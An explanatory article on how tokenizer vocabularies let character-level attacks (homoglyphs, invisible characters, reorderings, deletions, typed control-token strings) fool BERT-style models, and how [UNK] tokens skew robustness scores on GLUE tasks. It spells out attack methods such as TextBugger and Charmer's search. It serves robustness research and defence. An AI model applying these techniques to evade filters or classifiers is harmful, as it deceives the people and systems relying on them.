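# Tokenizer vocabularies as an attack surface, and their effect on tests of adversarial robustness

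## How do subword tokenizers represent text, and where can they fail?

A language model computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first converts text into numbers. It splits the text into pieces, called tokens, that appear in a fixed list of strings, the vocabulary. Each token has a number, its token ID. The model uses this ID to look up the token's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of learned values, in a table with one row per token. The rest of the model works from that vector. Training adjusts a token's row each time the token appears in the training text, which is mainly how the model learns what the token means as an input.

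The model therefore receives the spelling of a word only indirectly. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OLMo2-1B, a small open model. Its vocabulary includes " world" as a single token, with the preceding space, as well as the pieces " wor" and "ld". After "Hello", the model gives " world" a probability of about 0.03. After "Hello" and " wor", it gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005, although "ld" completes the same word. In training, the tokenizer always produced the single token, so the model was never trained on the two pieces in sequence.

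Subword tokenizers give common words one token each and split rare words into several, a compromise between vocabularies of whole words and of single characters. Older translation systems gave each word in their vocabulary its own token and replaced all other words with a single unknown token, usually written [UNK]. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) compared word-level and subword systems on 1,168 words from an English–German test set that had never occurred in training. The word-level system, without a backup dictionary, scored 0.0 out of 100, and the subword system scored 33.6. A vocabulary of single characters would also avoid most unknown words, but it makes sequences longer and requires more computation, as Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*.

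### Cleaning and splitting the text

Many tokenizers alter the text before they cut up any word. The reference code that Google (2018) published for BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to tasks such as classifying sentences, runs through the usual steps in this order:

1. It deletes null characters, the symbol that stands in for undecodable bytes, and everything that Unicode classes as a control or format character, a group that includes several invisible characters. Tabs, line breaks and unusual spaces become ordinary spaces.
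2. It puts a space on each side of every Chinese character and splits the text at spaces.
3. For the "uncased" versions of BERT, it lower-cases each word and strips the accents.
4. It separates every punctuation mark into a word of its own. Symbols such as "$" and "^" count as punctuation here.

BERT's code relies on Unicode normalisation to remove accents. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code, often allows the same visible character to be encoded in two ways. For example, "é" can be a single code or an "e" followed by a combining accent. Normalisation converts all such variants to one form. BERT's code uses the form that separates the letter from the accent, then drops the accent.

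Preprocessing before the subword split can change the result of an attack. Uncased BERT's tokenizer strips accents, so an accent that an attacker adds to an "e" never reaches the model. Cased BERT keeps the accent. A Cyrillic "a" in place of a Latin one reaches both models, because Unicode treats the two as different letters and stripping accents doesn't convert one into the other. Two groups that report attacks on "BERT" may therefore have attacked different systems. Skipping a preprocessing step can also create a weakness. According to Apache OpenNLP's *Package opennlp.tools.tokenize*, the documentation of a Java text-processing library, sending raw text straight to the word-splitting stage of an uncased model turns every capitalised word into [UNK]. A robustness test with that fault would count errors caused by the test as the model's own.

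### Byte-pair encoding

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as a data-compression method, and Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to words. The procedure starts with single characters. It counts all neighbouring pairs in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until it has made a chosen number of merges.

They illustrate the procedure with a toy corpus that contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The starting vocabulary is the ten letters in these words. Their program also adds an end-of-word symbol, which the working below leaves out.

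| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low |

The pair "s" and "t" also occurs nine times at the start, and the program breaks such ties by choosing the pair that appeared first. After four merges, the vocabulary has 14 tokens, made up of ten letters and four merged strings.

To tokenize new text, the program splits each word into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lowest" becomes two sensible tokens, "low" and "est", even though it doesn't appear in the corpus. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) gives the exact rule, which is to repeatedly apply the earliest-learned merge that fits anywhere in the text, at the leftmost place it fits, until no merge applies. Current tokenizers first cut the text into chunks, roughly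 words with their preceding space, and no token can cross a chunk boundary.

BPE in this form cannot represent a character that was absent from the learning text, because the character is not in the starting vocabulary and no sequence of merges can produce it. Sennrich and colleagues note that such characters remain unknown.

### WordPiece

BERT uses a different method, WordPiece. *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) explains that the name first referred to a tokenizer based on BPE but now usually means the longest-match procedure in BERT. Learning a WordPiece vocabulary also involves merges, but the tokenizer keeps only the final list of tokens, not the merge rules, according to the tutorial *WordPiece tokenization*.

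*Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes how WordPiece splits a single word. The tokenizer finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the word, cuts it off, and does the same with what remains. Pieces that continue a word start with ##, so "est" at the start of a word and "##est" inside one are different tokens with different embeddings.

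A toy vocabulary contains "low", "##est", and each of the ten letters from the BPE example, both with and without the "##" mark. For "lowest", the tokenizer tries "lowest", "lowes" and "lowe", finds none of them, and accepts "low". It then looks for "##est" and finds it on the first try, so the result is "low", "##est".

If no vocabulary entry matches the start of the remaining text, not even a single letter, the tokenizer discards the pieces it has already found and replaces the whole word with [UNK]. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of six entries: "a", "abcdx", "##b", "##c", "##cdy" and "##dz". "abcdz" splits into "a", "##b", "##c", "##dz", but "abcd" becomes [UNK] because no entry covers the final "d".

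The tokenizer also never revises an earlier match. Suppose the vocabulary held only "a", "ab" and "##bc". The word "abc" could split into "a" and "##bc", but the tokenizer takes the longest match, "ab", first, finds no "##c", and replaces the whole word with the unknown token. This can't happen with ordinary spelling if the vocabulary contains every letter both as a word-initial piece and as a "##" continuation. But a single character that appears nowhere in the vocabulary still turns the whole word into the unknown token.

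A word's length can also cause it to be replaced with [UNK]. Google's reference code does this to any word longer than 200 characters, without trying to split it. TensorFlow's text library has a default limit of 100 bytes, so a string of 150 English letters is within the first limit but over the second. Hardly any natural word comes near either limit, because the tokenizer first splits text at spaces and punctuation, but an attacker could reach them by deleting the spaces in a long sentence.

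### Bytes instead of unknown tokens

Computers store text as bytes, each with one of 256 possible values. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte and other characters take up to four. Byte-level BPE starts from the 256 byte values instead of an alphabet and learns merges as before. Because all text is stored as bytes, byte-level BPE can tokenize any text without [UNK].

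Byte fallback also lets a tokenizer represent any text. The tokenizer works on characters, as in the original BPE, and uses byte tokens only for characters missing from its vocabulary. Hayase and colleagues note that byte fallback never merges these byte tokens, so a missing character always remains a string of separate bytes, whereas byte-level BPE can merge the bytes of a foreign letter into one token if the letter appeared often enough in the training text.

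The table below compares the three schemes on the toy word, using the toy merges or vocabulary from above. The misspelling swaps two letters. The last column replaces the Latin "o" with a Cyrillic one, which looks the same, but UTF-8 encodes it as the two bytes D0 and BE.

| Scheme | "lowest" | "lowets" | "lowest" with a Cyrillic "o" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE on characters | low, est | low, e, t, s | l, [UNK], w, est |
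| WordPiece | low, ##est | low, ##e, ##t, ##s | [UNK] |
| Byte-level BPE | low, est | low, e, t, s | l, D0, BE, w, est |

Byte fallback would give the same five tokens as byte-level BPE here. The misspelling has much the same effect in every scheme, since every vocabulary contains all the letters. The schemes differ in how they handle the foreign letter. BPE on characters loses that letter, WordPiece loses the whole word, and byte-level BPE loses nothing, since a program could rebuild the original text exactly from the tokens. But byte-level BPE's output, like the others', no longer contains the token "low", and the model has to interpret two separate bytes between an "l" and a "w". Alqahtani and colleagues make the general point that byte-level methods leave the model to learn structure that a tokenizer would otherwise have supplied.

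Byte-level BPE is now the most common choice among open models. Hayase and colleagues list GPT-OSS, Llama 3 and 4, Qwen 1 to 3, and DeepSeek's models up to R1 as using it. Llama 1 and 2, Mistral and Yi use BPE in SentencePiece, a tokenizer library from Google that normally works on characters. WordPiece is found mostly in BERT and its relatives. Much of the published work on adversarial robustness used those models, so the whole-word [UNK] rule is more relevant to published attack results than to current practice.

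### How researchers score an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the model errs, although the correct answer has not changed. A film review with one misspelled adjective is still a negative review to any human reader, and a model that now labels it positive has failed. The usual measure is the attack success rate. Write f for the model, xᵢ for an input, yᵢ for its correct answer and xᵢ′ for the altered input. Then

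attack success rate = (number of i with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ) ÷ (number of i with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ).

The denominator of the attack success rate counts only inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack flips 450 of those. The attack success rate is 50%, and accuracy under attack is 45% if the attacker leaves the other 100 reviews alone. A paper that divided by all 1,000 reviews would report a success rate of 45%, the same number as the accuracy, so comparing results between papers takes some care.

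Tokenizers complicate the definition because whether the correct answer has changed is a judgement about the text, but the model receives only tokens. If the one adjective that reveals a review's sentiment becomes [UNK], a person can still read the word, while the model receives only a placeholder. If the model then misclassifies the review, the formula counts the attack as a success. It is much less clear that the error reveals anything about how the model handles language, because a person reading the sentence without that word might do no better.

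Most of the attack results in question come from a few English test sets. GLUE is a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, and four of them recur in attack papers:

- SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- MNLI gives two sentences from a range of genres and asks whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.
- QNLI gives a question and a sentence and asks whether the sentence contains the answer.
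- RTE asks whether one short text implies another, with only two possible answers and far fewer examples than MNLI.

SNLI, which is separate from GLUE, uses the same three-way classification task as MNLI, with sentences that describe photographs. According to Hayase and colleagues, SQuAD pairs passages with questions whose answers are always spans of the passage. GLUE's creators built QNLI from SQuAD's questions and passages, so an attack's success on both SQuAD and QNLI should not count as independent confirmation that it works.

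### Four ways for the step to fail

A tokenizer may have no token for some text. It then uses [UNK] in place of a character outside its vocabulary or, in WordPiece, the whole word containing that character. This discards all information in the replaced text, so different words become indistinguishable. For example, if "dreadful" and "delightful" each contain one unsupported character, BERT receives the same token ID and embedding for both.

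A tokenizer may split a word into tokens from its vocabulary that together spell the word but separately carry little of its meaning. Berglund and van der Merwe show this for GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 50,257 tokens. Every word of "taking a ride on a boat" has its own token, while "aboard" becomes "ab" and "oard", and "vessel" becomes "ves" and "sel". They regard splitting as a strength on the whole, since it lets a model cope with misspellings and unusual word forms. Alqahtani and colleagues cite evidence that minor typing errors can destabilise the split. Both can be true, because fragments are better than [UNK] but a model may still do worse with them than with the intact word. The difference needs to be measured, and it may depend on how often similar fragments occurred in training.

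Text may also contain the name of a control token. Besides ordinary strings, a vocabulary contains reserved entries that mark structure, such as the end of a document or, in the chat templates that format a conversation for the model, the start of a turn. According to Hayase and colleagues, tokenizers find these entries by plain string matching, before they split the text into chunks or apply any merges. If the tokenizer also runs that search over a user's text, a user who types the right string gets the reserved token ID, and the model cannot distinguish it from one that the developer's software inserted. BERT's reference tokenizer contains no such search. It treats square brackets as punctuation, so it splits a typed "[SEP]", the name of BERT's separator token, into brackets and letters.

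Finally, a vocabulary can contain tokens that the model has barely been trained on. This can happen when merges absorb every instance of a token into longer ones, as in the toy corpus. After four merges, "low" is one token, "lower" is "low", "e", "r", "newest" is "n", "e", "w", "est", and "widest" is "w", "i", "d", "est". These words use eight of the 14 tokens but never the other six ("l", "o", "s", "t", "es" and "lo"). A model trained on this text alone would have embeddings for all 14 but would have learned nothing about those six. The misspelling "lowets" would include two of them, "t" and "s". Sennrich and colleagues noticed a real instance, "safeguar", which occurred only inside "safeguard" in the text used to learn their vocabulary, though they observed no such symbol at test time.

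Large training sets make the problem rare for single letters, but it persists for strings that were common in the text used to build the vocabulary and scarce in the text used to train the model. OpenAI's vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to about 100,000 in GPT-4 and 200,000 in GPT-4o. Alqahtani and colleagues report that the last expansion shortened sequences, especially in languages other than English, but also added rare, under-trained tokens that occasionally cause erratic output, particularly in Chinese.

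## What does a model receive when text contains characters outside its vocabulary?

A single unusual character can remove a whole word from BERT's input while a person reading the text notices nothing. Take the review "The acting was dreadful", and suppose an attacker replaces the "e" in the last word with a look-alike letter from another script, one that BERT's vocabulary lacks. The reference tokenizer then processes the word as follows:

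1. Clean-up, accent stripping and splitting leave the word as it is, because the new letter is not a control character, an accented "e" or a punctuation mark.
2. WordPiece matches the start of the word with a piece such as "dr", finds no "##" entry for the new letter, and outputs [UNK] for the entire word.
3. The model looks up the embedding of [UNK] and receives nothing else about the word.

Losing the whole word is a design choice. TensorFlow's BERT tokenizer has a setting that splits off the unknown character and keeps the rest of the word, but it is off by default.

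A toy sentiment classifier shows how this can flip a label. It adds up one weight per token and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. "Acting" has a weight of 0.2, "dreadful" −3 and "delightful" +3. All other tokens, including [UNK], have a weight of zero.

| Review | Tokens | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting was dreadful | the, acting, was, dreadful | −2.8 | negative |
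| The acting was delightful | the, acting, was, delightful | 3.2 | positive |
| "dreadful" with one letter replaced | the, acting, was, [UNK] | 0.2 | positive |
| "delightful" with one letter replaced | the, acting, was, [UNK] | 0.2 | positive |

The altered reviews have opposite meanings but identical tokens. BERT computes its label from the tokens alone, so it must give both reviews the same label and get one wrong. On a set of such pairs, no classifier that uses this tokenizer can exceed 50% accuracy, regardless of training. The alteration does less damage when other words convey the same sentiment, as in "The acting was dreadful and I left early".

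### Unknown token, wrong pieces or no change

An unusual character doesn't always produce [UNK]. BERT's English vocabularies contain many non-Latin letters. They even include Chinese characters, because the English Wikipedia contains some Chinese words, according to a comment in Hugging Face's *bert tokenizer*, a copy of the reference code. If the vocabulary has the look-alike letter as a "##" continuation, WordPiece can split the altered "dreadful" into "dr", that letter and a few more pieces.

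These are the wrong pieces, but they still carry information. The altered "dreadful" and the altered "delightful" now give different token sequences, so the 50% limit no longer applies. A model could learn to tell them apart with further training, which is impossible when both words become [UNK].

Which of the two happens depends on the vocabulary file and on the letter's position, since a vocabulary may contain a letter at the start of words but not inside them. A claim that a character "becomes [UNK] in BERT" is reliable only if someone has checked the character in the vocabulary file for that version of BERT.

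The tokenizer may also remove the alteration before WordPiece runs, in which case the model receives the original tokens and the attack has no effect. Uncased BERT removes added accents, and the clean-up step removes invisible characters. PaddleNLP, another library with a BERT tokenizer, also keeps the clean-up step.

### TextBugger and the out-of-dictionary word

In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) set out to produce unknown words. They reasoned that a small misspelling will usually push a word out of a text classifier's dictionary, because the dictionary is far smaller than the number of possible letter strings. Their attack chooses among five edits, four that alter characters and one that replaces the word. In slides for the NDSS Symposium (2019), they put the four character edits under the heading "out-of-vocabulary phenomenon".

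| Edit | Example with "horrible" | Model with a dictionary of whole words | BERT's WordPiece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | horr ible | unknown words | short pieces |
| Delete a letter | horible | unknown word | short pieces |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | horirble | unknown word | short pieces |
| Substitute a similar-looking character or a neighbouring key | h0rrible | unknown word | short pieces |
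| Substitute a word of similar meaning | terrible | known word | known word |

The third column assumes that the dictionary doesn't contain the misspelling. In the last column, none of the edits produces [UNK], because BERT's vocabulary covers ordinary letters and digits. The original TextBugger therefore exploits unknown words only in models with whole-word dictionaries. The offline models that Li and colleagues built were all of this kind: a logistic regression and two older kinds of neural network, a CNN and an LSTM. They also attacked ten sentiment-analysis services and models, most of them commercial, but did not test BERT.

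To decide which words to edit when it can only query the model, TextBugger deletes each word in turn and measures how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls:

importance of word j = confidence on the full text − confidence on the text without word j.

This ranking suits unknown tokens because it finds the words whose absence does the most damage, and turning a word into an unknown token all but removes it. When the attacker has access to the model's internals, TextBugger ranks words by the model's gradients instead. In that setting, it succeeded on 86.7% to 95.2% of IMDB film reviews across the three offline models while changing 4% to 7% of the words. Editing a random 10% of the words succeeded less than 3% of the time.

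Those success rates combine all five edits, including replacing a word with a similar one, so they do not show how much unknown tokens contributed. Li and colleagues also found that capitalising "no" could change a prediction. They suspected that the word vectors distinguished upper from lower case, which would make this another example of skipped normalisation.

Later results under the name "TextBugger" may come from a different attack. TextAttack, an open-source library of published attacks, includes a TextBugger recipe whose comments quote the original examples, such as "0" for "o", but whose code calls a general homoglyph swap that TextAttack's documentation credits to a later paper, *Bad Characters*. Unlike a digit zero, homoglyphs from other scripts can produce [UNK] in BERT, so a score for "TextBugger on BERT" is hard to interpret without knowing which code produced it. Finding the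 number of unknown tokens in attacked GLUE sentences therefore requires counting them directly.

### Bad Characters

Misspellings are visible to readers. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied alterations that leave the displayed text looking the same, or so nearly the same that a reader wouldn't notice. *Fall of Giants* (2021) had already used zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, against commercial text services. Boucher and colleagues covered four classes:

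- **Invisible characters** have no visible shape. The experiments used three of them, including the zero-width space.
- **Homoglyphs** replace letters with look-alikes that have a different Unicode code.
- **Reorderings** store letters in the wrong order and add direction controls, which Unicode provides for mixing scripts such as Hebrew and English, so that the screen shows them in the right order.
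- **Deletions** insert an extra character followed by a backspace, so that the extra character doesn't appear on the screen.

The attacker in these experiments could query a model but not inspect it. A search program kept 32 candidate alterations, combined and varied them for up to ten rounds, and selected the one that did the most damage. The experiments set limits of zero to five alterations per text. Each invisible character or homoglyph counted as one alteration, but so did a reordering, which took ten inserted characters, and a deletion, which took two. The same number of alterations could therefore change the stored text by different amounts.

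Boucher and colleagues tested five open models and three commercial ones on translation, toxicity detection, textual entailment (the MNLI task), sentiment analysis and named entity recognition, which means labelling the names of people, places and organisations. In targeted attacks, where the attacker tries to obtain a particular wrong label, the best results with a budget of five were:

| Task | Model | Highest success rate |
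|---|---|---|
| Entailment (MNLI) | RoBERTa | 80.0% |
| Named entity recognition | BERT | 90.2% |
| Sentiment (six emotions) | DistilBERT, a smaller BERT | 79.2% |

The baseline for these rates is above zero. On MNLI, the attacker targeted each of the three labels in turn, including the correct one, so about a third of the attempts would have succeeded without any change to the text. For named entity recognition, one output token with the target label was enough to count as a success, and some sentences already contained a name of that type.

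Boucher and colleagues explain the damage mainly by unknown tokens and by words that break into the wrong pieces. Unknown tokens can't explain the damage to RoBERTa, a retrained relative of BERT, because its byte-level BPE can represent any character. In one example, five zero-width spaces reached the model as extra byte tokens and cut its probability for "contradiction" from 99.8% to 0.3%. The paper's MNLI results are therefore evidence about unfamiliar token sequences, not about [UNK].

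On the BERT and DistilBERT models, and on an IBM toxicity classifier, invisible characters had no effect. Boucher and colleagues suggested that the training data had included such characters or that the tokenizers ignored them. For BERT, the reference code supports the second explanation. Unicode classes all three invisible characters as format characters, and the code deletes those. The same rule gives a different result for each class of attack:

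| Class | Text left after BERT's clean-up | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | the original text | the original tokens |
| Homoglyphs | the word with a foreign letter | [UNK] or wrong pieces, depending on the vocabulary |
| Reorderings | letters in their stored, scrambled order | usually wrong pieces |
| Deletions | the word plus the extra character | usually wrong pieces |

For reorderings and deletions, the clean-up removes the control characters but not the changes they were hiding. For example, it removes a backspace but leaves the character that the backspace should have erased. The model then receives a misspelling that the reader never saw. The attacks that worked on BERT and DistilBERT therefore belonged to the classes that this clean-up cannot undo, and among these only homoglyphs could have produced [UNK].

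The commercial results date from 2021, and the services have since changed. But the method has spread, and TextAttack now includes it as a standard recipe. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) applied it to the evidence that automated fact-checkers retrieve, and *Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023) extended it to search engines, summarisation and plagiarism detection. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) used the same four classes to test how well GPT models understand source code. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) used homoglyphs to produce unrecognisable tokens that serve as a backdoor trigger.

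### Recovering the intended word

Readers can still make out the word, so a program might be able to restore it before the tokenizer runs. Boucher and colleagues tried this by turning each altered text into an image and reading it back with character-recognition software. On their translation examples, this stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack and most homoglyph attacks. It also lowered translation quality on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread it.

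Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, combined spelling with context. For each written word, their program counts the edits needed to turn it into each entry of BERT's vocabulary, an edit being an inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letter. It also considers different ways to divide the word into entries. It then masks one position at a time and has BERT predict the missing token from the rest of the sentence. For a candidate w, a written string s and a context c, the program scores

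P(w | s) × P(w | c), where P(w | s) is proportional to e^(−d) and d is the number of edits.

Each further edit therefore divides a candidate's spelling score by about 2.7. The altered "dreadful" from the earlier example is one edit away from "dreadful" and six from "delightful". If both words are in the vocabulary, the spelling score for "dreadful" is e⁵, or about 148, times the score for "delightful". The program would restore the wrong word only if BERT's score favoured "delightful" by a larger factor. Finally, the program uses OpenAI's first GPT model to help choose between the complete sentences that result from different ways of dividing the words.

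Keller and colleagues tested the program on 400 sentences from STS-B, GLUE's sentence-similarity task. They altered the sentences with ten kinds of character-level attack, including shuffled letters, missing vowels and look-alike characters. On most kinds of attack, the program perfectly restored 15 to 35 percentage points more sentences than a standard spellchecker or a neural network trained to correct typing errors. A version with added rules for particular attacks, such as a smaller penalty for replacing similar-looking characters, matched crowd-workers on the same task, and the general version did slightly worse than they did.

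When they removed one component at a time, performance fell most without the edit distance, which left the program to guess unfamiliar words from context alone. A model that receives [UNK] is in a similar position, so this result suggests that most of the recoverable information was in the letters that WordPiece discards. However, the attacks had altered many words per sentence, which left BERT with little context. The word behind a single [UNK] in an otherwise clean sentence would be easier to guess.

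A restored sentence can be fluent but have the wrong meaning. In one example, "Two larg dog runnin in some grass" became "a large dog running in some grass", which has the wrong number of dogs and could change the correct answer in an entailment task such as SNLI. Keller and colleagues measured restoration, not classification, so their results do not show how many successful attacks the program would have prevented. The program also introduced more errors into clean sentences than the spellchecker did.

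### Are such inputs a fair test?

One objection to attacks that produce [UNK] is that the model never receives the word it supposedly misunderstands. For example, when Abdelnabi and Fritz attacked fact-checkers by altering the key part of the evidence, they expected the verdict to change mostly to "not enough information". If the altered words reach the model as [UNK], that verdict is reasonable given the tokens it received, even though it is wrong about the text.

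The usual reply is that nobody deploys a model without its tokenizer. A customer whose complaint lands in the wrong queue is equally affected whether the fault is in preprocessing or in the model. People can also still understand the text. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) found that replacing characters with visually similar ones substantially reduced the performance of language-processing systems but affected human readers only mildly or not at all. In Li and colleagues' user study, readers correctly recognised 94.9% of the adversarial texts. Such inputs also exist outside laboratories, since *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible characters and homoglyphs survive delivery by text message.

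People cannot always read altered text. Keller and colleagues' crowd-workers failed on some heavily altered sentences and, like the program, wrote plausible sentences with a different meaning. A text that people can no longer read is not an adversarial example by the usual definition, whatever the tokenizer does with it. Text with one homoglyph in one word is much more likely to remain readable.

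For light alterations, the reply seems right about the deployed system. But a low robustness score for "BERT" doesn't show that the model is poor at understanding language, though a reader may well take it that way. If the same trained model recovers with a better clean-up step, the weakness was in the preprocessing. Such a step is easy to write for invisible characters, although some applications need those characters. It is much harder to write for homoglyphs, because Unicode had more than 143,000 characters in 2021, and Boucher and colleagues call mapping all the look-alikes a daunting task.

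A tester can separate the two explanations by asking people to label the attacked sentences, with a blank replacing each [UNK] the model received. If people make as many errors as the model, the attack has mostly measured how much each label depended on the missing words. If they do much better, the model has failed to use the context it did receive.

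## How much do unknown tokens and special characters change robustness scores on GLUE tasks?

Between 17% and 50% of the sentences that TextBugger uses to fool BERT contain unknown tokens, depending on the GLUE task. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) counted them in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, which compares a new attack, Charmer, with nine older ones. The counts don't show how many of TextBugger's successes would have failed without an unknown token. The researchers also reran Charmer with unknown tokens ruled out, which gives better evidence on that point.

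### How Charmer searches

Charmer looks for a small number of single-character edits that make a classifier err. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character.

The program adds an empty slot before, between and after the characters so that it can handle all three kinds of edit in the same way. The word "low" has seven positions: three letters and four slots. Filling a slot inserts a character, overwriting a letter replaces it, and emptying a letter's position deletes it. A text of L characters has 2L + 1 positions, so with an alphabet of A characters it has at most (2L + 1) × (A + 1) variants one edit away.

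On SST-2, a sentence has about 214 positions on average and the alphabet has 55 characters, which makes about 12,000 variants. Charmer tests only some of them:

1. It puts a space in each position in turn and measures the damage, which is the model's highest score for a wrong label minus its score for the correct one.
2. It keeps the 20 positions where the space did the most damage.
3. At each of these positions, it tries a deletion and every character in the alphabet, which makes 20 × 56 = 1,120 variants on SST-2.
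4. It keeps the most damaging variant. If the model still gives the correct label, it starts again from that variant, up to a limit of ten edits.

A faster version, Charmer-Fast, keeps one position instead of 20.

Whether an attack produces unknown tokens depends mostly on its alphabet, the set of characters it can use. To avoid odd characters, Abad Rocamora and colleagues restrict their Charmer attack to characters that already occur in the task's evaluation data. That gives 55 characters for SST-2, 72 for RTE and 81 for MNLI, nearly all English letters, digits and punctuation. QNLI's alphabet has 233 characters, including Greek, Cyrillic and Chinese ones.

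Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer to attack the BERT models that TextAttack publishes for each task. They used at most 1,000 test examples per task, and on tasks with two texts they altered only the second. Charmer succeeded on 100% of SST-2 and MNLI examples, 97.68% of QNLI and 97.01% of RTE. The average number of edits ranged from 1.1 to 1.9 across these tasks.

### Unknown tokens in the attacked sentences

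Most of the attacks produced no unknown tokens. Five of them replace whole words with words from lists of ordinary words or from a model's own vocabulary, which BERT can represent. DeepWordBug, which misspells words with ordinary letters, also produced none, because WordPiece has an entry for each letter. Neither did Charmer on SST-2, MNLI and RTE, where BERT's vocabulary covers the whole alphabet.

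Unusual characters do not always produce unknown tokens. The CWBA attack filled SST-2 reviews with characters from other scripts but produced no unknown tokens, because it builds its replacements from tokens already in the model's vocabulary.

TextBugger was the main exception. At least one unknown token appeared in 28.99% of its attacked sentences on SST-2, 49.93% on QNLI (compared with 10.76% for Charmer), 31.66% on MNLI and 16.78% on RTE. The examples that Abad Rocamora and colleagues print contain homoglyphs from other scripts, so the version of TextBugger they ran goes beyond the original's digit-for-letter swaps.

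The percentages show that "attacked sentences" means only those on which the attack succeeded, not every sentence it tried. BERT labels 806 of the 872 SST-2 sentences correctly (92.43%), and TextBugger succeeds on 552 of those (68.49%). The unknown-token figure of 28.99% matches 160 out of 552. It cannot be a share of 806, because 233 sentences would give 28.91% and 234 would give 29.03%. The same check points to successful attacks on the other three tasks.

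On QNLI, 342 of TextBugger's 685 successful attacks contained an unknown token. The other 343 did not, so its success rate without unknown tokens would be at least 37.9% (343 of the 904 sentences that BERT had labelled correctly).

| Task | TextBugger's successes | Successes with [UNK] | Reported success rate | Lowest possible rate without [UNK] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 552 of 806 | 160 | 68.49% | 48.6% |
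| QNLI | 685 of 904 | 342 | 75.77% | 37.9% |
| MNLI | 717 of 840 | 227 | 85.36% | 58.3% |
| RTE | 149 of 201 | 25 | 74.13% | 61.7% |

For QNLI, MNLI and RTE, the number of correctly labelled sentences is inferred from the paper's success rates for several attacks. The two QNLI percentages have different bases, so subtracting 49.93 from 75.77 gives a minimum that is too low (25.84%).

The last column gives a lower bound, the success rate if every attack with an unknown token would have failed without it. TextBugger chooses among several edits for each word, so if the homoglyph were unavailable it would use another edit, which might work just as well. Its success rate on QNLI without unknown tokens could therefore be anywhere from 37.9% to about 75.77%. Narrowing this range requires an ablation that reruns the attack with the relevant characters barred.

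### What happens when unknown tokens are barred

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran an ablation for Charmer on QNLI. They removed from Charmer's alphabet the characters that BERT turns into [UNK], such as the Mongolian tugrik sign, and repeated the attack.

| Attack on QNLI | Success with [UNK] allowed | Success with [UNK] barred | Average edits, allowed and barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 97.68% | 97.68% | 1.94 and 1.95 |
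| Charmer-Fast | 94.69% | 94.47% | 2.21 and 2.19 |

Without unknown tokens, Charmer succeeded just as often, and Charmer-Fast succeeded on two fewer of the 904 sentences. An unknown token had appeared in 95 of Charmer's 883 original successes, so subtracting those successes, as was done for TextBugger, would have put Charmer's minimum success rate at 87.2%. The unknown tokens were incidental to Charmer's success. Its search had picked them because they did slightly more damage than the next-best edit.

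TextBugger's success rate might fall more than Charmer's did, because TextBugger has fewer alternatives to choose from. DeepWordBug uses only misspellings with ordinary letters and still succeeds on 71.57% of QNLI sentences and 81.39% of SST-2 sentences, compared with 75.77% and 68.49% for TextBugger. This suggests that TextBugger's true success rate is well above the minimum, although the comparison is imperfect because DeepWordBug's altered texts are less similar to the originals by the paper's measure.

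RoBERTa allows another rough check, because its byte-level BPE doesn't need an unknown token. If unknown tokens caused much of TextBugger's success on BERT, TextBugger's success rate should fall on RoBERTa, and by more than DeepWordBug's.

| Task | TextBugger on BERT | TextBugger on RoBERTa | DeepWordBug on BERT | DeepWordBug on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68.49% | 61.10% | 81.39% | 84.27% |
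| QNLI | 75.77% | 67.39% | 71.57% | 64.34% |
| MNLI | 85.36% | 86.36% | 84.88% | 78.41% |
| RTE | 74.13% | 71.43% | 65.67% | 62.67% |

Only SST-2 clearly fits that prediction. On QNLI, where half of TextBugger's successes on BERT contained an unknown token, both attacks do seven or eight points worse on RoBERTa. On MNLI, TextBugger does slightly better on RoBERTa, while DeepWordBug does worse. RoBERTa was also trained differently from BERT, so small differences mean little, but a large, general effect of unknown tokens would probably show up here.

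### Special characters that BERT can represent

Charmer's most common edits insert punctuation and symbols, such as brackets, full stops, commas, question marks, percent signs and dollar signs. BERT has tokens for all of these. The edits do damage because BERT's tokenizer treats each of these characters as a separate word, so inserting one inside a word splits that word in two.

In one SST-2 example, Charmer replaces the first letter of "charming" with a percent sign. A reader sees a typo in a positive review. The tokenizer splits off the percent sign, so the model receives "harming", a real word with the wrong meaning, rather than [UNK], which would discard the word's information. The model then labels the review negative.

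Some edits could also do this to human readers. In an MNLI example, Charmer changes "are not able to be searched" to "are Got able to be searched". Many people would guess that "Got" was a typo for "not", but without "not" the sentence means the opposite, so the correct answer may no longer be the same. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which applies character-level attacks to the text encoder of the image model CLIP, cites a similar finding that changing a single character can turn one word into another, so that an image generator draws a different object.

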